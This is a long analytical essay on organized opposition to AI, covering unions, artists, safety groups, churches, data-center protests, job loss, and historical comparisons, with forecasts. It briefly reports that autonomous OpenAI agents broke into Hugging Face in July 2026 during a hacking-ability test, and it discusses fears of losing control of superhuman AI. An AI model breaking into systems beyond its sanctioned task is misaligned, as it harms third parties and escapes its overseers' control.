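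The writers' and actors' unions bargained over the terms on which studios could use AI, as the knitters of Nottinghamshire had over machines, and neither union asked studios to give it up. The writers won a rule that studios can't make them use AI, and the actors won the right to refuse, or charge for, digital copies of themselves. Video game performers then struck from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI, and won similar rights.

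The next round of contract talks in Hollywood was calm. The writers approved a new contract in April 2026 and the actors approved theirs in June. According to Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, a walkout never seemed likely, and union leaders say the deal protects members against synthetic actors made with AI. Just over 91 percent of the actors who voted were in favor, but about 19 percent of those eligible voted, half the share in 2023. Members may have been satisfied, or they may have left the decision to others because the result was never in doubt.

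The new contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The studios wanted the extra year for stability, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union agreed only after employers made it worthwhile. A union has the most power when a contract is about to expire, so although AI changes every few months, the actors won't have another good chance to bargain over it until 2030.

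Few other workers have organizations like these. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* reports on a June 2026 Ipsos poll of 1,533 American workers, conducted for a progressive policy group. Two-thirds expected AI to make working life worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers. But only 12 percent of Black workers and 4 percent of white workers expected it to replace their own job, and people who expect only others to be laid off have much less reason to risk a strike.

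Employers cited AI when they cut more than 100,000 American jobs in 2026, according to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026). These cuts don't seem to have led to any strike on the scale of Hollywood's. Only about 6 percent of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and people who have already lost their jobs can't strike.

The engineers who build AI have more power, because companies compete to hire them. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, describes how Google employees pressed the company in 2018 to leave Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage. Thousands signed a letter, a few resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. They objected on moral grounds, since none stood to lose income from the contract. A later letter from Google and Amazon staff against a contract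 with Israel did not end that contract, and Reis finds some evidence that such resistance has weakened.

### Artists and authors

Artists object to AI because image and text generators compete with them for commissions, and because companies trained those generators on their work without asking or paying. These complaints are hard to separate, and an open letter of October 2024 made both in one sentence, calling unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods" of the people who made the works. More than 10,000 artists, authors and musicians initially signed it, and the total later passed 50,000.

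Artists who feel their work was stolen have someone to blame. An author can search a list of pirated books and find her own, while an illustrator with fewer commissions can't easily prove that AI is the cause. In 2024 three authors filed a class action against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was legal but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books.

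A class action of this kind largely avoids the free-rider problem. Three named authors and their lawyers did the work, and the others could claim a share by filling in a form. The size of the settlement is therefore almost no evidence of how many authors would have marched. The settlement also addressed only the complaint about theft. Anthropic could go on training models, and a single payment of $3,000 won't replace the commissions lost over a career.

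Boycotts of AI have been more personal than organized. In December 2022 artists covered the portfolio site ArtStation with images reading "No to AI," but the site continued to allow AI art. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 99 percent of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85 percent refused to use it at all. Artists who hate AI may have been more likely to respond, but refusal still seems common.

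Artists also put pressure on one another. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, writers suspected of using AI have lost book deals, prize nominations and jobs. These penalties are what Olson calls selective incentives, and they work much like the Luddites' threats against reluctant knitters. They also hurt innocent people, because nobody can reliably tell who used AI. Suspicion has fallen disproportionately on new and nonwhite authors.

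IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes how artists and activists in Britain were organizing beyond social media by June 2026 over copyright, jobs and creative control. Their main success had been to discredit a government plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. The government published the results of its consultation in December 2025. Only 3 percent of online respondents supported the plan, and 88 percent wanted companies to need a license in every case.

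### Luddite as an insult and a label

Supporters of AI still use "Luddite" as an insult. NPR's *Get with the times* quotes David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, dismissing the claim that AI will destroy jobs as a "Luddite idea." The journalist Brian Merchant, who calls himself a Luddite and wrote a history of the movement, told NPR that the original Luddites opposed "technology being used to exploit people."

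Merchant's description suits the stocking knitters better than the croppers, who would not accept the shearing frames on any terms. It also doesn't fit everyone who now uses the Luddite label. Members of the Luddite clubs on American campuses often give up smartphones because they think social media harms their mental health. In June 2026 anonymous activists in New York held a series of social-media-free events called the "Summer of Ludd." Giving up a phone is a way to avoid a technology, whereas the first Luddites were trying to force employers to change.

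Students have also booed graduation speakers who praised AI. They were worried about finding work, and joining in was easy because they were already sitting together.

### Safety groups and their crowds

Safety groups say that companies could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and that everyone could die as a result. This is an imposed-risk grievance on the largest possible scale. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants governments to stop companies from developing the most advanced systems until this can be done safely. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. One of its founders went on hunger strike outside Anthropic for about a month in 2025.

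Far more people have signed statements than have joined protests. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and the public supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

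Attendance at protests in 2026 was much lower:

| Date | Protest | People |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | March past AI companies' offices in London | More than 300 |
| 17 September | "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October | San Francisco part of a walkout in 50 American cities and campuses | About two dozen |
| 21 November | PauseAI rally for a moratorium | About 1,000 |
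| 5 December | "March Against the Machines" in London | Hundreds |

The February figure comes from PauseAI (2026), which helped organize the march and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. A volunteer who marched wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) that thousands were there. PauseAI's lower number is more believable, because organizers rarely understate their own crowds. The two San Francisco counts come from Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) and KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) gives the November figure.

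If the largest of these rallies drew 1,000 people, the superintelligence statement had at least 100 signatures for every person who attended. This ratio overstates how reluctant signers were to protest, because most lived too far away to come. But it is consistent with the petition experiment, in which few people did even the small thing they had said they would do.

Attendance is growing, however. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which the group's protests double in size every seven months until a million people march in Westminster. At that rate, February's crowd of 300 would have grown to about 700 by late November. The reported crowd was larger, but two protests are too few to establish a trend. Even if the doubling continued, growing from 1,000 people to a million would take ten more doublings, or almost six years.

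The last two London marches also show how hard it is to define an AI safety protest. PauseAI joined the February march, but its partner Pull the Plug has a much longer list of complaints. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* mentions misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and invites people to join the December march in climate, student, trade union and other blocs. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) describes giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Nobody can tell from a head count how many marchers feared extinction and how many objected to billionaires.

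Violence is another risk for a small movement. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both groups then faced questions about the attack. Someone who thinks a company may kill everyone could conclude that almost anything is justified, so these groups have to work harder than a union does to keep their followers peaceful.

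### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, autonomous AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. If this was what Walsh calls a "suddenly imposed grievance," it should have drawn first-time protesters.

Newcomers arrived two months later, in mid-September, when tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). The article links the surge to stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 percent chance of human extinction. Joseph Miller, who runs the group, said that only he and one other person took part in its first protest, in 2023. He said everything had changed "suddenly last week," when the public learned that AI researchers sincerely believed AI could kill everyone.

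Other reports from the same days also lead with the warnings. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) presents the protest outside Downing Street as a response to an Anthropic researcher's estimate of the risk. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) reports that PauseAI held one of the first German rallies of this kind in Berlin, after the heads of large AI companies had warned about superintelligence over the weekend. The break-in probably made such warnings more believable, but it did not draw large street protests on its own in July or August.

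Newcomers turned out much sooner after the Three Mile Island accident, but people there had fled their homes and could see the cooling towers. The victim in the Hugging Face incident was a company most people had never heard of, nobody was hurt, and the danger was what more capable agents might do later.

Signing up didn't always lead to protesting either. Two days after the protest at Downing Street, about two dozen people came to the rally in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. If 20,000 people joined PauseAI in September, fewer than 5 percent of them came to the November rally, because some of the 1,000 people there had been members for years.

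The surge reached politicians. More than 70 members of the British Parliament were already pressing Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support international safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). His deputy, Louise Haigh, told the annual congress of British trade unions that the government needed to "heed the warnings." No government has agreed to the pause that PauseAI wants.

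### Churches

Churches have made many statements about AI. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, passed a resolution on it in 2023. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump supporting useful AI tools but opposing autonomous machines that nobody can control. A year later Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

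These statements don't seem to have led churchgoers to march, boycott or petition, though small parish events may have gone unreported. But the Congress of Christian Leaders and an interfaith association joined groups including SAG-AFTRA, the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and a large teachers' union in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep people in charge of AI. An organization's leaders can decide to endorse a declaration without committing its members to do anything.

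Lack of organization can't explain why churches have campaigned less against AI, since they campaigned hard over stem cells in Missouri. But opponents of embryo research wanted governments to stop one specific practice. Church leaders mostly accept AI and object to some of its uses, so congregations have no obvious bill to oppose or building to picket. Many churchgoers also use chatbots themselves.

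It may be too early to judge the encyclical. Leo XIV has said he chose his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 letter *Rerum Novarum* defended the right of workers to form associations. Catholic trade unions developed in several European countries afterward, but this took decades.

### Do AI companies feed the fear?

Luccioni and LaCroix, a computer scientist and a philosopher, argued in November 2026 that AI companies feed public fear of AI. They compare the fear to a moral panic, in which politicians and newspapers exaggerate the threat from a disreputable group, but argue that here the executives and investors who sell the product are raising the alarm. Claiming that a technology could end civilization also advertises its power, which attracts investment. Such claims can justify licensing rules that small competitors can't afford to meet, and they draw attention away from pollution,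 lost work and copied art.

Luccioni and LaCroix add that "AI" covers chatbots, surveillance cameras, climate models and imagined future machines. They argue that protesters who attack it as a single menace strengthen the companies' story, in which the machine acts and nobody is responsible. They cite the Hugging Face incident, which they describe as a failure of corporate security that OpenAI's defenders could present as strange behavior by rogue agents.

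The events of September support part of this. Warnings from people inside AI companies frightened the public and probably drew more protesters than PauseAI had recruited in three years. But the new protesters joined a group that wants to stop those companies from building their next models, which makes it seem less likely that the warnings were a marketing campaign.

A company can also benefit from fear without spreading it for that purpose. Many of the warnings come from people with nothing to sell, including Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Miller told Foot that he understood why people suspected a "bizarre marketing stunt" but that many of the world's top scientists agreed about the risk. People in the industry have also spent heavily to prevent the rules that fear might produce. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that a political network whose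 backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. The industry may want the fear without the rules, but if so, it is taking a considerable risk.

Talk of extinction also probably does not crowd out other complaints. Opposition to data centers spread fastest in the same year warnings of extinction became front-page news. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At the October walkout in San Francisco, people demanding a freeze on AI development also carried signs about water and the power of technology companies.

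Luccioni and LaCroix's argument depends most on the assumption that the danger is inflated. They treat catastrophe as speculation and cite an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down by 19 percent. That experiment dates from early 2025, and AI models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Their point about responsibility at Hugging Face is sound, but the agents can be dangerous even if OpenAI is at fault for failing to contain them.

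### Why the results differ

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, examined 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build or use AI. They concluded that outcomes depended on a combination of conditions, including whether people could trace a concrete harm to someone, whether they formed visible coalitions, and whether the institution had an alternative to its current system. Because they chose well-documented cases, their collection can't show how often challenges succeed. In one case, British students protested in August 2020 against an algorithm that had lowered many of their exam grades. The government could use teachers' estimates instead, and universities were about to allocate places. The government withdrew the algorithm four days after publishing the grades.

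The four campaigns against AI differ on similar points:

| Campaign | Organization | Target | Bargaining power | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood unions | Members, staff and funds built up since the 1930s | A few studios that negotiate together | They can stop production | The day a contract expires |
| Artists and authors | Guilds and lawyers, but scattered freelancers | Companies that copied their work | Courts can award large damages | Court dates |
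| Safety groups | Mostly new groups with few staff | Several companies and governments at once | Little except publicity and votes | None fixed |
| Churches | Congregations that meet every week | No particular company or law | They can influence voters | None |

Safety groups planned marches in Paris, San Francisco, New York and Washington for 14 November, four days before President Trump was due in China for a summit where he would meet President Xi Jinping. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* gives the Paris route, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, and the demand for an agreement to end the AI race. The summit gives the marchers a date and two people to address, but neither president loses anything if their demand is not met, whereas a studio loses money every day that it has no actors.

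Hollywood had all four advantages, so this comparison can't show which mattered most. The churches' experience suggests that organization isn't enough without a target. The Project Maven case suggests that bargaining power can make up for small numbers, and that people with a moral objection can use that power as effectively as people who fear for their pay.

Turnout is therefore a poor measure of how strongly people feel each grievance. PauseAI had spent about $600,000 since 2023, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. The pro-AI political network started with more than 160 times as much. The same paper describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI but said she couldn't act without public support. Donors worried about AI had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade, but the money went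 to research, think tanks and advice to governments. This was a professional movement in McCarthy and Zald's sense, and it had no local branches to call on when the public became alarmed.

Age and experience don't explain everything, though. The nonprofit Irreplaceable, which organized the October walkout, started only in August, but its founders had led climate groups, civil rights organizations and national unions. They arranged protests in 50 places within about two months, yet only two dozen people came to the one at OpenAI. The Screen Actors Guild, which later became part of SAG-AFTRA, began in 1933 and won recognition from the studios in 1937, after its members voted to strike. It was then only about a year older than PauseAI is now, but its members included stars the studios couldn't replace.

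## What the cases predict about coalitions and timing

Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly over AI, five months after ChatGPT came out, while English farm laborers rioted 44 years after the first threshing machine. A forecast about opposition to AI has to allow for delays that vary this much, and it is only useful if it gives dates and numbers that could turn out to be wrong.

### From first use to protest

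The dates below are approximate, and choosing a peak year is partly a matter of judgment.

| Technology | First use | Wide adoption | First organized opposition | Peak | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocking frames, England | 1589 | By the 1700s | By 1778 | 1811–12 | From spring 1812 |
| Threshing machines, England | 1786 | After 1810 | 1830, after scattered attacks | November 1830 | By February 1831 |
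| Nuclear power, Western Europe and US | 1950s | 1970s | 1956 | 1975–86 | Late 1980s |
| GM food, Europe | 1996 | Never | 1996 | 1998–99 | After 2004 |
| Embryonic stem cells, US | 1998 | Never | By 1996 | 2001–07 | After 2007 |
| Generative AI at work, US | 2022 | By 2025 | 2022–23 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Large AI data centers, US | About 2023 | Still spreading | By 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46 percent of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025. That survey is the basis for saying that generative AI has reached "wide adoption."

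The time since a technology's invention predicts very little about when opposition will peak. Opposition peaked more than 200 years after the first stocking frame but only about three years after GM soybeans reached Europe. The gap seems to have shortened over time, but that may be because the two oldest cases are about livelihoods and the next three are mostly about risk or morality. People who fear an accident or object on principle can protest before anyone uses the technology, while workers have usually acted only after a machine cut their income. The Hollywood strikes came early because the unions already existed and their contracts were about to expire.

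Protest came much sooner after a trigger. The Swing riots followed the poor harvest of 1829 by about a year, and European protests against GM soybeans began within months of the British government's admission about mad cow disease. But a trigger is easy to pick out afterward, and England had other bad harvests without a wave of riots. The table also leaves out technologies that never met mass opposition, such as self-checkout tills, so it can't show how likely a movement is.

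### Sites and accidents

Local siting decisions, accidents and concentrated job loss could each set the timing of opposition to AI. Siting decisions are the easiest to predict, because a council has to schedule a vote. In the American nuclear data, protest rose near canceled reactors, at least while there were other reactors to oppose. The data center movement should therefore keep spreading as long as developers keep proposing sites, and shrink within a year or two if they stop. If protests fell after proposals did, that would be weak evidence that people had come to like AI.

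Nobody can predict when an accident will happen, but Three Mile Island gives some idea of what might follow one. Before the accident, about 60 percent of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30 percent opposed it. Immediately afterward, support and opposition were each at about 45 percent. Support recovered somewhat within months, then fell again when an official report on the accident brought a second wave of news coverage.

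The size of the accident doesn't fully explain the reaction, since earlier American reactor accidents, including some that killed people, had attracted far less attention. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to hide it, had opened 12 days earlier. The plant's owner also gave reassurances that it later had to withdraw.

If an AI accident happened, the public would already distrust technology companies and have seen many films about dangerous machines. Support for AI development would fall by about 15 points within weeks and then partly recover if opinion moved as it did in 1979. Street protest would vary more from place to place. After Chernobyl, it grew mainly where opponents were already organized and politicians disagreed, so an AI accident should produce larger crowds in London, where safety groups already march, than in cities without such groups.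 This forecast applies to an accident that hurts people or cuts off a service they depend on, and the Hugging Face break-in did neither.

### The jobs that are missing

Job loss could produce the largest movement, but the timing of that movement is the hardest to predict, because job loss can go on for years without any single event to protest against. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The researchers found that the gap came from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

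White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have grown by about 800,000 instead. Nobody was dismissed from the jobs that were never created, so no worker can identify a date when they lost one.

The losses are also thinly spread. According to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), the core white-collar sectors employ 34 million people and have been losing an average of 19,000 jobs a month. That is about one job in 1,800 each month. By contrast, a single threshing machine could take winter work from most of the men in a village.

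Young people have had a harder time. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used payroll records to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace:

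1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19

The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and most of the change comes from reduced hiring.

AI may not be the main cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the missing white-collar jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed occupations.

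However, the true cause may matter less for predicting protest than what people blame, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues about layoffs. Employers have encouraged people to blame AI by citing it when they cut jobs. Politicians could still persuade them to blame something else, as they did with trade and immigration.

Some forecasts imply much faster losses. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three levels of disruption that Anthropic has since outlined. If one in five of the 34 million core white-collar jobs disappeared over four years, the economy would lose about 142,000 a month, more than seven times the recent rate. Employers could hardly cut that many jobs by hiring fewer people,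 so they would need large layoffs. Laid-off workers would have a specific date and employer to point to, and former colleagues to organize with.

### Can people organize if nobody hired them?

An applicant who has heard nothing from 200 companies has no workplace to picket, no union and no particular employer to accuse. The applicant can't tell whether a company chose software, another candidate or nobody. On this reasoning, slow hiring should produce a lot of unhappiness and little protest.

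But graduates without jobs have organized elsewhere. *Why unemployed graduates' associations formed in Morocco and Tunisia but not Egypt* compares three countries where graduate unemployment rose after governments cut back on guaranteed public jobs. In Morocco, the rate rose from 6.5 percent in 1984 to 26.2 percent in 1993, and unemployed graduates founded a national association in 1991. Tunisians founded one in 2006, under a dictatorship that routinely repressed the association's members. Egyptians had a similar grievance and somewhat more freedom to protest in the early 2000s, but they founded no such association.

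The comparison attributes the difference to student politics. Left-wing student unions in Morocco and Tunisia had trained activists who saw work as a right and blamed the state for denying it. In Egypt, Islamists controlled the student unions when graduate unemployment became serious, and they offered graduates moral reform, job training and other help instead of a campaign for jobs. All three countries had student networks, so networks alone were not enough. Three countries are too few to rule out other explanations, but the result is consistent with the idea that people need someone to blame before they mobilize.

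The Moroccan groups also had an unusual answer to the free-rider problem. According to *From Contestation to Conciliation*, each group demanded public jobs for its own members, so someone who stayed home might miss out on a job. The government negotiated over recruitment and created 3,400 posts when it feared graduates would join wider protests in 2011.

American graduates have the time and the group chats to organize. Arab Reform Initiative's *Gen Z 212 Earthquake Youth Shaking Morocco’s Politics* describes how young Moroccans organized in 2025, discussing plans daily on the messaging platform Discord and protesting in all the main cities. But the American government never promised graduates a job, and their unemployment is far below Morocco's in 1993. Many owe student loans to the federal government, which could give them a target. However, a campaign to cancel the loans or create public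 jobs would not be opposition to AI, even if AI had caused the unemployment.

People who can't get the job they trained for usually take another one, so they do have an employer. Lucky, reviewing Noam Scheiber's book *Mutiny* (2026), describes how college graduates who were underemployed after the 2008 recession reenergized the American labor movement. Some of the best-known union campaigns, such as Starbucks, didn't begin until 2021. These campaigns were about pay and conditions at the companies that had hired the graduates, not the ones that had turned them down.

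Mobilization could be quicker this time. LRI Online's *Same generation, same moment* argues that the generation most favorable to unions is also losing entry-level jobs to AI. LRI is a labor-relations consultancy, so it may benefit if employers worry about unions. But Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) quotes a software engineer and union member who sees a "large groundswell" of organizing among technology workers who realized they could lose their jobs overnight. These workers still have jobs to protect, which supports the view that fear of layoffs organizes people more readily than slow hiring does.

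Slow hiring, then, will most likely lead to more union campaigns and more votes against incumbents, but few protests against AI itself. RAISE US may also reduce the pressure. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that it started with more than $500 million for training and other help, and that its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, one of its two founders, warned that unemployment could "destabilize our country and our democracy."

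### Agreeing on what to stop

Groups that oppose a project for different reasons can work together easily when the question is whether to allow it. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 voters, 350 want a data center. Another 300 oppose it only because of their electricity bills, 200 because of noise and water, and 150 because they object to AI. The project loses 650 to 350, and the opponents never have to discuss what they would accept instead.

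If the developer agrees to pay for its own power lines, and the 300 people worried about their bills believe it, the project wins by 650 to 350. The developer only has to satisfy enough people to change the majority. The opponents could promise one another not to settle separately, but each group gains by breaking the promise once it gets what it wants.

The 150 people who object to AI have the most to lose from such a deal, because no concession about power or water helps them. They also have a reason to campaign on bills, just as opponents of embryo research in California campaigned on public debt. A coalition's slogans may therefore understate how many of its members object to AI itself.

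Alliances have often broken up when one faction got what it wanted. Middle-class and working-class campaigners fought together for parliamentary reform in 1831 and 1832. The Great Reform Act gave the vote to many of the middle-class reformers but few of the workers, who later formed their own movement, Chartism. Campaigners for labels on GM food split in 2016, when the Organic Trade Association supported the federal compromise and other groups denounced it for letting companies use codes that shoppers have to scan. Disagreements over tactics can also divide a coalition, as happened in the Clamshell Alliance.

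Opponents of AI can unite around a pause, but they disagree about many other policies. HumansFirst and the Democratic Socialists of America can both support a moratorium on data centers, but they would probably not agree on who should own the power plants. Construction unions already support data center projects. Artists may accept payment for the use of their work, and regular license fees would give them a reason to want AI companies to survive. Safety groups would gain nothing from a licensing deal that let training continue.

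Local coalitions should therefore last until a developer or government makes a serious offer, and national ones should split when legislators start writing detailed rules. New York will test this forecast when the state finishes its environmental review. If the groups that supported the pause jointly reject every set of conditions, the forecast is wrong.

### Users who wanted a model back

AI users can also organize. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, an older model, for most users. Within hours, thousands of people posted complaints and petitions, many with the hashtag #Keep4o. In response, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

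*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the social network X. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, for example as a friend, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or creative projects. Some did both. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four each, so they can't show what most users thought.

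Lai concludes that taking away people's choice turned private disappointment into a protest about rights. That is plausible, but the evidence is posts that both complained about losing a choice and used the language of rights, and these are nearly the same complaint. The protesters also had other advantages, since posting took little effort, they had one company to address, and many were paying customers who could leave. Their victory was temporary, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

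The #Keep4o protesters were angry that a new model had replaced an old one. Although they were defending an AI system, some might have welcomed the pause PauseAI wants on building more advanced models, because it would leave everyone with the chatbot they already use. A ban on AI companions, however, would take something away from them. How quickly Alabama's IVF patients won legal protection suggests that a ban on a popular use of AI would meet organized resistance within weeks. A pause on new data centers should meet much less resistance from users, since few people know which building runs their chatbot.

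Jedlička expects a longer-lasting conflict between people displaced by AI and an "AI-loyalist" bloc made up of AI's owners and the people whose income depends on it. Organized labor's split over data centers is an early sign of this. But many people would belong on both sides, such as an illustrator who has lost commissions to AI and uses it to do her taxes.

### Forecasts of a backlash

Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, argues in *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?* that only job loss is likely to produce sustained protest against AI. Worries about privacy and misinformation have lasted for years without leading to mass protests. Job cuts would affect people of every income and both parties. But if the cuts spread from one industry to another over many years, protests may never overlap long enough to become a movement.

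He compares this with the early 1960s, when many Americans blamed automation for high unemployment. The scare led to a presidential commission, which recommended guaranteed incomes and government jobs, but unemployment soon fell and the feared future never arrived. This is a useful case because it is missing from most histories of resistance. It suggests that fear alone doesn't sustain a movement if people can find work. The fear is widespread again: a Pew Research Center survey found that 71 percent of Americans expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024, according to Northeastern Global News' *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intellgience?*

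Weinberg's forecast missed the opposition to data centers, which spread to hundreds of places in 2026 without mass layoffs. He could reply that the crowds were small and that a larger movement still needs job loss to unite it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted turmoil in the market for junior programmers in late 2026 and an anti-AI protest of 10,000 people in Washington. By 5 December, the largest reported march or rally specifically about AI had drawn about 1,000. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that, earlier in the year, 200 people marched on Virginia's capitol over data centers and about three dozen gathered outside OpenAI. The scenario was about right on the worry but overestimated the crowd roughly tenfold, although the data center protests of 18 July may have exceeded 10,000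 people across all their sites.

### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

AI affects many occupations, while most earlier machines threatened one trade. This could produce a larger movement, because accountants, translators and programmers would all have the same complaint. But Olson's argument implies that a group that large would have more trouble organizing than the croppers, who knew one another. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals may be better placed to organize than earlier displaced workers. They have money and education, but they have less experience of unions and, for now, a better chance of finding another job.

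Wide use of AI makes a movement to ban it less likely, but doesn't rule out one over pay, ownership or where to build data centers. More than a billion people already use AI, and people seldom campaign to abolish something they use every day. Steven Vallas, a sociologist who studies technology and work, told Northeastern Global News that technologies often become "more convivial" once people adopt them. But the stocking knitters used their frames every day and still broke them in a dispute over terms.

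AI also changes faster than the earlier technologies. A nuclear plant took about a decade to build, which gave opponents time to find one another and go to court. AI companies release new models every few months, so a union or legislature may agree on rules for one kind of system just as employers move to another. But rapid change makes sudden layoffs more likely, and sudden losses draw more newcomers into the opposition than gradual ones.

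Unlike most Luddites and Swing rioters, opponents of AI can vote, and the data center elections of 2026 showed that voting can work. Much of the opposition to AI may therefore never appear in the streets, so comparing its crowds with those of 1812 or 1830 will make it look weaker than it is.

### Dates to watch

| Date | What to check | Result that would suggest a growing movement |
|---|---|---|
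| Every month | Stanford's employment gap for exposed workers aged 22 to 25 | It passes 25 percent before November 2027, or experienced workers fall behind too |
| Early 2027 | Number of American workers whom unions represent | A clear rise from 16.5 million in 2025, especially in offices |
| July 2027 | New York's environmental review of data centers | Opponents reject the state's conditions together |
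| November 2027 | Largest AI safety march in London | More than 3,300 people |
| End of 2028 | American unemployment | Above 10 percent |
| November 2028 | Local votes on data centers | More than 47 measures, with most still passing |
| Mid-2030 | Hollywood actors' contract expires | A strike mainly about AI |

The gap would reach roughly the 25 percent threshold in November 2027 if it kept widening at its recent pace, so passing it sooner would mean the trend had accelerated. The London figure comes from PauseAI UK's scenario of doubling every seven months, starting from 1,000 people in November 2026. The unemployment figure comes from a scenario described by Euronews (2026), in which AI also causes a recession by mid-2027.

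The forecast about jobs would most clearly be wrong if 100,000 people marched against AI before the end of 2027 while employers were still cutting jobs mainly by not hiring. It would also be wrong if employers laid off hundreds of thousands of office workers within a few months, publicly gave AI as the reason, and no strikes or large protests followed within a year.
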